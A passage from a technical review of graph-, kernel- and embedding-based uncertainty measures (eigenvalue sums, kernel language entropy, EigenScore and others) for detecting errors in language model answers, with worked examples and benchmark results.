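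| | Canberra | It's Canberra | Sydney | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| It's Canberra | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Sydney | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 |

The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.22 and 0.95, so U = 1 + 0.78 + 0.05 = 1.83, whereas hard clustering gives two clusters. When no eigenvalue exceeds 1, as here, U equals the sum of 1/dᵢ over the answers, or 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1.2. An answer with many near-duplicates has a high degree, so it adds little to U.

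If Sydney's similarity to the other two answers were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the answers would probably still form two hard clusters, but the eigenvalue sum would fall to 1.43. McCabe and colleagues use the same sum to help estimate how many meanings are missing from a small sample.

### Degree and eccentricity

The degree score is the average dissimilarity over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself. With m answers,

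U = (m² − Σ dᵢ) / m²

In the example the degrees add up to 5.2, so the score is (9 − 5.2)/9 = 0.42.

Eccentricity measures how far the answers lie from their common centre. Their positions come from the Laplacian's eigenvectors, since similarities alone don't provide them. Lin and colleagues keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below a cut-off and use each answer's entries in them as its coordinates. The eccentricity is the square root of the sum of the answers' squared distances from their average position. In the example, a cut-off of 0.5 leaves two eigenvectors. Each Canberra answer is 0.41 from the centre and Sydney is 0.82 away, so the eccentricity is 1.00.

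The cut-off can make eccentricity change abruptly. If Sydney's similarity to the other answers rose from 0.25 to 0.30, the second eigenvalue would rise from 0.45 to 0.51, and the calculation would exclude its eigenvector. The eccentricity would then fall from 1.00 to 0.07, while the degree score would fall only from 0.36 to 0.33.

The measures also respond differently to group sizes. The table gives their values for ten answers when every similarity is 0 or 1 and matching is transitive.

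| Group sizes | Eigenvalue sum | Degree score | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9, 1 | 2 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.34 | 1.41 |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.58 | 1.73 |

With K groups, the eigenvalue sum is K and the eccentricity is √(K − 1), so neither distinguishes one stray answer from an even split. The degree score does, because it is the chance that two answers picked at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, belong to different groups. It therefore ranks questions in the same order as the quadratic Rényi entropy of the cluster shares.

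### Uncertainty about a question, confidence in an answer

Semantic entropy gives each question a single score. If a model answers Canberra nine times and Sydney once, both answers get the same score, although the samples support Canberra far more. Lin and colleagues therefore separate uncertainty, which describes the whole distribution of answers to a question, from confidence, which describes one answer. For a bell curve, the variance measures uncertainty, and a value deserves less confidence the more standard deviations it lies from the mean.

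The number of clusters and the eigenvalue sum measure only uncertainty, but degree and eccentricity also give each answer a confidence score. Degree confidence is dⱼ/m, which is 0.67 for each Canberra answer in the three-answer example and 0.40 for Sydney. When similarities are all 0 or 1, it is the share of sampled answers that match the given answer. Eccentricity confidence is the negative of an answer's distance from the centre, which is −0.41 for each Canberra answer and −0.82 for Sydney. Neither score is a probability of being right, though Lin and colleagues show that a simple adjustment using graded answers can turn them into one.

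### The 2023 experiments

Lin and colleagues tested the measures on CoQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with 20 sampled answers per question. The models were OPT and LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, LLaMA 2, and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also graded the answers and agreed with human graders about 95% of the time. The table shows some of the AUROCs for the measures that use entailment probabilities as weights.

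| Model and questions | Number of clusters | Eigenvalue sum | Degree confidence | Eccentricity confidence | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA 2, TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA, Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA 2, Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | not tested |

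The eigenvalue sum did better than the plain count in every row, so keeping the degrees of similarity helped. The lead over semantic entropy is less certain, because Lin and colleagues probably used the flawed 2023 formula, as the corrected version was not yet available. They also tuned their own measures, choosing the NLI model's temperature and the eccentricity cut-off using 1,000 calibration questions.

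Confidence scores helped a great deal with LLaMA and OPT but hardly at all with LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5. LLaMA 2 was sampled at a lower temperature, and post-training may have narrowed GPT-3.5's answers, so both probably produced fewer stray answers for a confidence score to identify. Lin and colleagues' grading also favours confidence scores because it covered all 20 samples, including the stray ones, whereas the Oxford studies graded one separate answer that was close to the model's best. A system that shows users only such an answer should gain less from confidence scores.

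The choice of similarity measure generally mattered more than the choice between eigenvalue sum, degree and eccentricity. Entailment usually worked best. With OPT on Natural Questions, the eigenvalue sum had an AUROC of 0.77 with entailment weights and 0.68 with contradiction weights. One reason is that bad answers needn't contradict each other. For example, a model's answers to why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating included "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". These counted as similar under contradiction weights, so the estimated uncertainty was low, whereas entailment weights gave a high estimate. But contradiction did slightly better with GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, with an AUROC of 0.70 compared to 0.69 for entailment.

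Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, the degree score's AURAC was 0.80 with three answers, 0.84 with ten and 0.85 with 20. Random refusals scored 0.61 and perfect ones 0.87. Refusing the more uncertain half of the questions raised accuracy from 62% to about 90%.

### Keeping the direction of entailment

Averaging the entailment probabilities in the two directions loses information. If "1 October 1998" entails "1998" with probability 0.96, and the reverse has probability 0.10, the average is 0.53. Two answers that each entail the other with probability 0.53 get the same weight.

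Da, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*, keep both numbers. Their graph has a link in each direction, weighted by the entailment probability plus the Jaccard similarity. They divide each row of the weight matrix A by its total, which turns the weights into the probabilities of a random walk from answer to answer. The random-walk Laplacian is then

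L = I − D⁻¹A

where D contains the row totals. They apply the same sum of max(0, 1 − λ) to its eigenvalues. If every relation is equally strong in both directions, the result equals Lin and colleagues' eigenvalue sum for the same weights.

Without the Jaccard term, the directed sum for the two date answers is 1.42, compared with 1.31 after averaging. One-way entailment therefore counts as more uncertain than two half-strength relations. But the directed sum can rank answer sets in a questionable order, as two cases with entailment probabilities of 0 or 1 show:

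| Sampled answers | Averaged weights | Directed weights |
|---|---|---|
| "1 October 1998", "3 March 1998", "1998" | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| "London in 1998", "London", "1998" | 1.83 | 2.33 |

Averaging doesn't distinguish these cases. The directed sum does, but it is higher for the second set, whose answers are all compatible, than for the first, where two answers conflict. An asymmetric matrix can also have complex eigenvalues, for which the formula isn't defined as written.

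Da and colleagues also use Llama 3 to complete fragmentary answers before comparing them. For the question "How many students became heroes?", the model expands "These three" to "Three students became heroes", which makes the answer's relation to the others easier to detect. They then put the directed score and an existing measure on a common scale and average them.

On CoQA answers from GPT-3.5, this combination raised the AUROC of the number of clusters from 0.51 to 0.67, but raised that of the entailment-based eigenvalue sum, its closest undirected equivalent, only from 0.677 to 0.681. The first gain is unsurprising because the number of clusters is a weak measure and half of the combined score comes from a better one. The second gain includes the effects of completing the answers and averaging two scores, so there is little evidence that direction itself helps.

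### Later tests

Newer comparisons support graph measures for short answers and for outputs of up to a paragraph. McCabe and colleagues ranked the eigenvalue sum in the leading group, along with kernel language entropy, which applies a heat kernel to a similar graph.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) tested many scores on question answering, translation and summarisation. The table shows results for two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, by length of output. The metric is the prediction rejection ratio, which divides the improvement from refusing the most uncertain outputs by the improvement a perfect ranking would achieve. Random refusal scores 0.

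| Score | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Number of clusters | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Degree, entailment | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Degree, contradiction | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

The answer's probability did best on the shortest outputs, many of which are probably replies to multiple-choice questions. When the whole answer is one letter, the token probabilities give the exact distribution, and sampling can only approximate it. The entailment-based degree score clearly did better on longer outputs, although length is confounded with task.

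The grader may also have favoured NLI-based scores. Vashurin and colleagues graded these outputs with AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text supports another, which is close to what an NLI model does. On translation, NLI-based scores clearly performed best under AlignScore, but no method stood out under COMET, a metric designed for translation.

Agnimo and colleagues found much sharper limits in 2026. The table shows AUROCs averaged over LLaMA 2 7B, LLaMA 2 13B and Mistral 7B, with ten samples per question. In the last column, a model errs when it accepts a question's false premise that some invented thing exists.

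| Score | Short factual answers | Long factual answers | Faithfulness to a supplied text | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, entailment | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Degree, contradiction | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Eccentricity, entailment | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Eccentricity, contradiction | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Number of clusters | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
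| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the response | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

On short answers, most graph measures did better than semantic entropy, but counting the clusters did nearly as well as the best of them. On the last two tasks, the measures were no better than guessing. On faithfulness, they were mostly worse than guessing, because the samples agreed more when the response contained unsupported statements. The faithfulness test combines summaries, answers to questions about passages, and descriptions of data, so differences between these tasks may partly explain the reversal.

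Agnimo and colleagues found that contradiction weights did better than entailment weights on long factual answers, the opposite of Vashurin and colleagues' result. The results probably differ because the two groups used different kinds of long answers. Vashurin and colleagues' longest outputs had up to 1,000 characters, and for tasks such as translation every sample should say the same thing. Agnimo and colleagues' long answers contained between 19 and 39 claims on average. Two such answers can both be accurate but cover different facts, so neither entails the other, but a contradiction between them is still a sign of error.

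Eccentricity with contradiction weights was the only graph measure among the seven scores with the highest average AUROC across the four tasks. Its ranking of responses also differed greatly from those of the other six, so it may catch errors that they miss. Agnimo and colleagues suggest considering contradiction-based graph measures for factual questions when only a model's text is available, but they didn't test whether combining these measures with other scores improves detection.

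## Kernel, embedding and nearest-neighbour measures

Hard clustering treats any two answers in different clusters as equally far apart. In an example from *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as from "house". A model that alternates between "apple" and "granny smith" therefore looks as uncertain as one that alternates between "apple" and "house". The graph measures of Lin and colleagues use degrees of similarity but aren't entropies. Kernel language entropy is an entropy that uses degrees of similarity, and it has semantic entropy as a special case.

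### From entailment labels to an entropy

The calculation starts from the same sampled answers as semantic entropy:

1. An NLI model labels every pair of answers in both directions. Each direction contributes 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The sum, between 0 and 2, is the weight of the link between the two answers.
2. The weights form a matrix W. Subtracting W from the diagonal matrix D of its row totals gives the graph's Laplacian, L = D − W, here without Lin and colleagues' normalisation.
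3. The heat kernel K = e^(−tL) turns these links into similarities, with the setting t controlling how far similarity spreads.
4. Dividing each entry Kᵢⱼ by √(KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ), and then by the number of answers, scales the kernel to unit trace, meaning that its diagonal adds up to 1.
5. The eigenvalues λ of the scaled kernel give the uncertainty, −Σ λ ln λ.

The quantity in the last step is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use to measure how mixed the state of a quantum system is. The eigenvalues can stand in for probabilities because they are never negative and add up to 1. The eigenvalues of a raw similarity table may not meet these conditions. For example, if the similarity is 0.9 between answers A and B and between B and C, but 0 between A and C, one eigenvalue is −0.27, which has no real logarithm.

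The heat kernel measures similarity as heat flow. If one unit of heat starts at answer i and flows along the links for a time t, Kᵢⱼ is the amount that reaches answer j. Heat can pass through intermediate answers, so two answers with no direct link can still have some similarity. With t = 0.3, the conflicting dates "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" have a similarity of 0.08 because both are linked to "1998". The entropy of the three answers is 0.98 nats, regardless of their order.

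Nikitin and colleagues also tried the Matérn kernel, K = (2ν/κ² I + L)^(−ν), where I is the identity matrix, κ sets the scale and ν sets the smoothness. It is more flexible and approaches the heat kernel as ν grows, but the heat kernel did best overall.

With two answers of scaled similarity s, the kernel has the eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

| Similarity | Eigenvalues | Von Neumann entropy (nats) |
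|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00 |

The entropy falls slowly at first as similarity increases. A similarity of 0.5 reduces it by only about a fifth, so answers have to be very similar before they count as nearly the same.

### Semantic entropy as a special case

A suitable kernel reproduces semantic entropy exactly. Suppose two answers share a meaning and a third differs. The kernel for this grouping has a block of equal entries for each cluster and zeros elsewhere:

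| | Canberra | It's Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| It's Canberra | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Sydney | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Its eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the von Neumann entropy is 0.64 nats, the same as the discrete semantic entropy of three answers split into clusters of two and one.

In the general proof, Nikitin and colleagues represent each cluster with m answers and probability p by an m-by-m block filled with the value p/m. An m-by-m block of ones has one eigenvalue of m and the rest are zero. Scaling it by p/m changes the m to p and leaves the zeros unchanged. The kernel is block-diagonal, so its eigenvalues are those of its blocks taken together. Its nonzero eigenvalues are therefore the cluster probabilities, and their entropy is the semantic entropy.

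The theorem shows that kernel language entropy can express everything semantic entropy can, as well as distinctions that hard clusters can't capture. It doesn't show that those distinctions improve error detection. The theorem also applies to a specially built kernel, and McCabe and colleagues point out that the heat kernel used in practice generally gives different values from semantic entropy.

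### The scale of the kernel

The setting t has a large effect on the entropy. For two answers joined by a link of weight w, the heat kernel gives a similarity of tanh(tw). If t is close to 0, even paraphrases have a similarity near 0. If t is 5, two answers that are merely neutral to each other have a similarity of 0.9999, so their entropy is practically zero.

Nikitin and colleagues propose choosing t without graded answers. They start with a graph that has no links and plot its entropy as they fill in the links one at a time. At large values of t, the entropy drops to zero after only a few links, so the score can't be used to distinguish a loosely connected set of answers from a tightly connected one. They rule out such values and pick from the rest, with t = 0.3 as the default. In their tests, the default settings did about as well as settings tuned on 100 questions per dataset.

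The table applies the default heat kernel to ten answers. Answers within a group all entail one another.

| Ten sampled answers | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All in one group | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Nine in a group, one contradicting them | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Two groups of five, neutral to each other | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Ten different answers, all neutral to one another | 2.30 | 1.30 |
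| Two groups of five, contradicting each other | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| Ten different answers, all contradicting one another | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Even complete agreement gives 0.15 nats, because with ten answers and t = 0.3 the heat hasn't spread completely evenly, but this doesn't affect ranking. More importantly, semantic entropy is the same whether two groups of answers contradict each other or are merely neutral, while kernel language entropy is more than twice as high when they contradict each other. Kernel language entropy is also higher for an even split between two contradictory answers than for ten different but compatible answers.

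Each direction contributes 1, 0.5 or 0, so a link's weight can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. The default version therefore extends strict clustering with a coarse scale that separates one-way entailment, neutrality and contradiction. This should help when correct answers vary in detail, since an answer with an extra fact is often neutral towards a shorter one. It also makes the score depend on whether the NLI model can distinguish neutral from contradiction, which strict clustering does not require.

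### The 60 comparisons

Nikitin and colleagues tested twelve models on five question sets, making 60 combinations. The models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1, used DeBERTa to compare them, and used Llama 3 8B to grade a separate low-temperature answer.

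The main criterion was how often one method had a higher AUROC than another. A difference counted as statistically significant if a method won in at least 62% of the 60 combinations. Kernel language entropy beat every baseline by this standard, but the test treats the combinations as independent even though they share models and questions. The next table gives AUROCs for the two largest instruction-tuned models, averaged over the five question sets.

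| Method | Llama 2 70B Chat | Falcon 40B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Kernel language entropy, heat kernel | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Kernel language entropy, heat kernel mixed with a semantic-entropy kernel | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The largest gain was on arithmetic problems, where the heat kernel raised Llama's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.76. On Google queries with Falcon, it scored 0.76, slightly below semantic entropy's 0.78, though each of these figures has an uncertainty of about 0.03.

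Semantic entropy did worse here than in the *Nature* study, which used much the same question sets but had GPT-3.5 compare the answers. With DeBERTa as the judge, strict clustering may have put many reworded sentences in separate clusters, and a kernel that treats neutral pairs as partly similar would partly correct for this. In one example, Llama 2 70B Chat answered correctly, but semantic entropy was high because the clustering matched only two of the answers. Kernel language entropy was lower because it also used weaker similarities between answers. Part of its advantage may therefore come from being less affected by the judge's errors, and a better judge could reduce that advantage.

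The advantage was clear for instruction-tuned models but marginal for base models. Nikitin and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes token probabilities less reliable, which would hurt the methods that depend on them. For base models, they recommend mixing in semantic entropy's cluster probabilities.

They say the method takes about as much compute as semantic entropy. That is true of sampling, but the kernel needs a label for every pair of answers in both directions, while greedy clustering usually needs fewer labels.

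### Nearest neighbours

Semantic nearest neighbour entropy, from Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, avoids both clusters and eigenvalues. It needs only the answers' text and a function f that measures how similar two answers are:

U = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp( f(i, j) / τ )

An answer with many close neighbours has a large inner sum, which lowers the uncertainty. When the scale factor τ is small, the most similar answers dominate the sum. This factor is unrelated to the sampling temperature.

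Discrete semantic entropy is again a special case. Suppose exp(f/τ) is 1/n for two answers in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. The inner sum for each answer is then its cluster's share of the answers, and averaging −ln of that share over the answers gives the discrete semantic entropy. With other choices of f, the score can also reflect how similar the answers within each cluster are and how close the clusters are to one another.

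According to McCabe and colleagues, the best-performing version in the original paper used τ = 1 and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. ROUGE-L is an odd choice for a measure of meaning, because it can't recognise a paraphrase that uses different words. At τ = 1 the exponential ranges only from 1 to 2.72, so an answer with no words in common still counts more than a third as much as an identical one. The score then behaves much like average word overlap. For ten answers, it ranges from −3.30 when they are identical to −2.46 when they have no words in common.

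The original tests covered question answering, summarisation and translation, using six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven methods and placed this measure sixth, just ahead of ordinary semantic entropy.

### Semantic density

Kernel and nearest-neighbour entropies give one score per question. Semantic density, by Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, scores an individual answer. It borrows the idea of probability density, treating an answer as trustworthy if it lies in a crowded region of meanings. In the version that Agnimo and colleagues ran, the density of an answer y is

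SD(y) = [ p̄(y) + Σ p̄(s) K(s) ] / [ p̄(y) + Σ p̄(s) ]

where the sums run over the sampled answers s, p̄ is the length-normalised probability, and K(s), derived from an NLI model, measures how far a sample agrees with its neighbourhood around y. The negative of this density serves as the uncertainty score.

Suppose the samples are "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Sydney", with normalised probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The answer "Canberra" has agreement values of 1, 0.9 and 0 with these samples, so its density is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.45)/2.0 = 0.83. The answer "Sydney" agrees only with the third sample, so its density is (0.3 + 0.3)/1.7 = 0.35.

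The method needs token probabilities. Qiu and Miikkulainen compared it with six other methods on four question sets, using seven models, including Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x22B.

### Covariance of embeddings

Measures based on embeddings can do without an entailment judge. EigenScore, introduced by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, takes the embeddings from inside the language model that wrote the answers. In Agnimo and colleagues' implementation, each answer's embedding is the hidden state at its last token. The software subtracts from each vector the average of its own entries, takes the inner product of every pair of vectors, and adds a small constant α = 0.001 to the diagonal of the resulting matrix. The score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues:

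U = (1/n) Σ ln λₖ

The score is high when the embeddings point in many directions, since the eigenvalues are then of similar size, and very low when the embeddings nearly coincide and most eigenvalues are close to zero. The table compares the score for two answers with the von Neumann entropy, using embeddings scaled to length 1.

| Similarity of the two embeddings | Von Neumann entropy | EigenScore |
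|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | −0.83 |
| 1 | 0.00 | −3.11 |

EigenScore depends most on the smallest eigenvalues, which have almost no weight in the von Neumann entropy. The value of −3.11 for identical embeddings comes almost entirely from α, which raises an eigenvalue of 0 to 0.001. With ten answers, each exact duplicate lowers the average sharply, so the score is partly a count of duplicates. The lengths of the embeddings also affect the score. Scaling to unit trace would remove the effect of their overall size.

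EigenScore needs no calls to an NLI model, but it needs the language model's hidden states, so it can't be used with models that return only text. *INSIDE* also tries to catch errors that every sample repeats. Its feature clipping cuts off extreme values in the hidden states to make the model less overconfident, so that a repeated wrong answer may start to vary. Few methods in this family target such errors, but with clipping the samples come from a slightly altered model instead of the one the user is talking to.

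*INSIDE* reports significant improvements on several models and question-answering benchmarks. But a covariance of embeddings has no term for contradiction, so it can detect disagreement only to the extent that the embeddings separate conflicting answers.

### Soft communities and Rényi entropy

A 2026 method combines embeddings with entailment. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, let each answer belong partly to several groups, which they call communities:

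1. The weight of a link is the geometric mean of two similarities, one from sentence embeddings and one from the NLI model's entailment scores in both directions. If the embeddings give 0.90 but entailment gives only 0.05, the weight is 0.21.
2. The eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian give each answer a position, and a softmax turns the position into degrees of membership that add up to 1.
3. Each community gets a prototype, the sum of the answers' embeddings weighted by membership. The prototypes, weighted by the communities' sizes, form a kernel scaled to unit trace.
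4. The score is the quadratic Rényi entropy of the kernel's eigenvalues, −ln Σ λ².

For a kernel over the answers themselves, this order-2 entropy could be computed without the eigenvalues, because Σ λ² equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The score would be the negative logarithm of the average squared similarity, which is close to Lin and colleagues' degree score. Li and Du build their kernel from prototypes instead, so the equivalence isn't exact, but their results show how close the two scores are. The table gives AUROCs averaged over CoQA, TriviaQA, BioASQ and Natural Questions, with ten answers per question.

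| Model | Semantic entropy | Eigenvalue sum | Kernel language entropy | Degree score | Soft communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.801 | 0.778 | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.782 | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.793 | 0.786 | 0.807 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.800 | 0.782 | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.821 |

The new method had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but its average lead over the degree score was only 0.004 to 0.006. Changing the order of the entropy had a larger effect. For Llama 3.2 1B, the average AUROC rose from 0.796 at an order of about 1, which corresponds to von Neumann entropy, to 0.809 at order 2. Li and Du chose order 2 after seeing these results on the same four question sets, so some of the lead for this model may come from tuning on the test data.

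Replacing soft membership with hard assignment lowered the average for that model from 0.809 to 0.794. However, the soft memberships come from a softmax whose output changes when an eigenvector's sign is flipped, and that sign is arbitrary. As written, the method could therefore give different scores for the same answers on different numerical software.

### Relatedness mistaken for agreement

Two answers can have high similarity because they agree or only because they are about the same kind of thing. "Canberra" and "Sydney" are both Australian cities, so a sentence-embedding model tends to place them close together, even though they contradict each other as answers to the question about Australia's capital.

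If an embedding model gave two incompatible answers a similarity of 0.8, their von Neumann entropy would be 0.33 nats, less than half of what it should be. A correct answer with an added detail might have a similarity of only 0.7 to "Canberra" alone, giving an entropy of 0.42 nats. The score would then be higher for a harmless difference in detail than for a conflict over the answer.

Li and Du measured part of this effect by varying how much the embeddings contributed to the links. For Llama 3.2 1B, average AUROC was 0.794 with links based almost entirely on embeddings, 0.804 with links based almost entirely on entailment, and 0.809 with an even mix. They attribute the lower score with embeddings to answers that are close in topic but factually inconsistent. A separate baseline that used only sentence embeddings had the lowest average AUROC of the ten methods for every model, at 0.73 to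 0.75.

Their own method still partly has this problem, because entailment helps separate the communities but the final kernel is again built from embeddings. Suppose the graph divides the answers cleanly into equal Canberra and Sydney communities whose prototypes have the same length and a similarity of 0.8. The eigenvalues are then 0.9 and 0.1, and the quadratic Rényi entropy is 0.20 nats instead of 0.69.

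The definition of kernel language entropy allows the same mistake. Nikitin and colleagues say in a footnote that their kernels may encode relatedness more broadly, including antonymy, as between "hot" and "cold". In their opening illustration, they compare two models with the same cluster probabilities and argue that one deserves a lower uncertainty because its answers, including "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace", are more alike. That is reasonable if both names are acceptable answers. But if the question asks who proved a particular theorem, a model that alternates between two mathematicians is wrong at least part of the time, and the similarity of its answers is no reason to assign it a lower uncertainty.

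Entailment labels reduce the risk because an NLI model can mark "Canberra" and "Sydney" as contradictory. Given the names without the question, however, it may label them neutral. With the default kernel, ten answers split evenly between the two cities would then score 0.61 nats instead of 1.37. No fixed scale of similarity is right for every question, as the apple example shows. "Apple" and "granny smith" are compatible descriptions of a fruit, but they are different answers to a question about its variety.

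### Whether the extra settings pay off

McCabe and colleagues object that measures of this kind are harder to interpret than semantic entropy and introduce more choices.

| Measure | Needs | Main settings besides sampling and the choice of judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy | text | label weights, type of kernel, scale, normalisation of the Laplacian |
| Nearest neighbour entropy | text | similarity function, scale factor |
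| Semantic density | token probabilities | form of the agreement kernel |
| EigenScore | hidden states | layer and token to read, α |
| Soft communities | text | embedding model, mix of similarities, number of communities, sharpness of membership, order of the entropy |

Versions of the same measure also differ in these choices. In Seifi and colleagues' version of kernel language entropy, a link's weight counts only the directions in which entailment holds, so neutral and contradictory pairs both get zero weight, whereas Nikitin and colleagues' weights distinguish the two.

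In their ranking, kernel language entropy beat semantic entropy on newer models with the default t = 0.3 and no tuning, but simpler estimates of the number of meanings did about as well as kernel language entropy. In Li and Du's results, it beat one of those estimates, the eigenvalue sum, for all four models, but the equally simple degree score matched or beat it. The evidence is therefore stronger for using degrees of similarity than for using a kernel to do so.

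The strongest recent evidence for kernel language entropy comes from Seifi and colleagues' tests on twelve models that answer questions about images. Yarin Gal co-authored both this study and the original paper. Seifi's study used the same ten samples and the same judge for both semantic measures, so the comparison isolates the effect of the scoring method. The table shows AUROCs by answer length.

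| Method | Short | One sentence | Long | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| P(true) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Kernel language entropy did better than semantic entropy at every length and was the best single method overall. With its error rate capped at 20%, a system could answer 46% of questions using kernel language entropy and 41% using semantic entropy.

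The gain over methods that need much less computation was smaller. Seifi and colleagues also built a router that uses token entropy for short answers and P(true) for longer ones. It matched the kernel's average AUROC of 0.74 and answered 48% of questions at the same error limit, with about twice the computation of a plain answer. The router needs token probabilities, so it can't work when a model returns only text.

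These measures perform less well on a broader range of tasks. In Agnimo and colleagues' comparison of 46 scores, kernel language entropy, semantic density and EigenScore all ranked outside the top seven by average AUROC.

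## What counts as the same answer: detail, context and ambiguous questions

Whether two answers mean the same thing can depend on the question and on what the person asking needs. In the BSkyB example, semantic entropy flagged a sound answer because the judge had treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. Farquhar and colleagues also describe the opposite error. When asked what encephalitis is an inflammation of, a model answered "brain" in some samples and "central nervous system" in others, and the system treated the two as the same. They are different answers to that question because the central nervous system also includes the spinal cord.

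In both pairs, one answer is more specific than the other. The full date entails the year, and an inflammation of the brain is an inflammation within the central nervous system. A rule based only on how the two answers are related therefore can't give the right result for both pairs.

Whether the same two answers belong in one group can also depend on the question. In the Zeus example from Lin and colleagues, "Olympia" and "Greece" differ because the question asks for a city. If it had asked for the country, both answers would indicate Greece.

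### Why two-way entailment is strict about detail

Strict two-way entailment separates any two answers that differ in detail, even if the detail is irrelevant, because the vaguer answer does not entail the more detailed one. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* objects that the strict test creates more clusters than necessary when both answers settle the question.

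Differences in detail alone can raise the entropy considerably. If seven of ten answers give the full date and three give only the year, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.61 nats, even though the answers don't contradict each other. An even split between two incompatible answers gives 0.69 nats.

Judges don't apply the strict standard consistently either. In the refinery example from the *Nature* study, some samples named the "industrial sector" of construction and one named the "heavy industrial sector". The second is more specific, just as a full date is more specific than a year, but Farquhar and colleagues report that all the samples were grouped together.

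### What the remedies cost

The table shows how four approaches would treat the two problem pairs if the judge labelled every entailment correctly.

| Approach | "1998" and "1 October 1998" | "Brain" and "central nervous system" |
|---|---|---|
| Strict two-way entailment | apart (wrong) | apart (right) |
| Non-defeating rule | together (right) | together (wrong) |
| Default kernel language entropy | mostly alike | mostly alike |
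| Prompt that asks for "the year only" or "the organ" | together (right) | apart (right) |

The non-defeating rule, which requires entailment in only one direction and no contradiction, always ignores differences in detail. It therefore handles the BSkyB case correctly but not the encephalitis case.

Graded similarity is a compromise that adds only a little uncertainty when answers differ in detail. With the default kernel, ten answers split evenly between the year and the full date score 0.31 nats, compared with 0.15 for complete agreement and 1.37 for two groups that contradict each other. The small increase suits this harmless difference, but an even split between "brain" and "central nervous system" would also score 0.31, which would understate a difference that decides whether the answer is right.

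Giving the judge the question would not have helped in the BSkyB case, because the judge already had it. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether one answer "semantically entails" the other, and "1998" does not entail "1 October 1998", whatever the question. They used a looser standard for grading than for grouping, asking GPT-4 whether an answer meant the same as the reference answer "within the context of the question".

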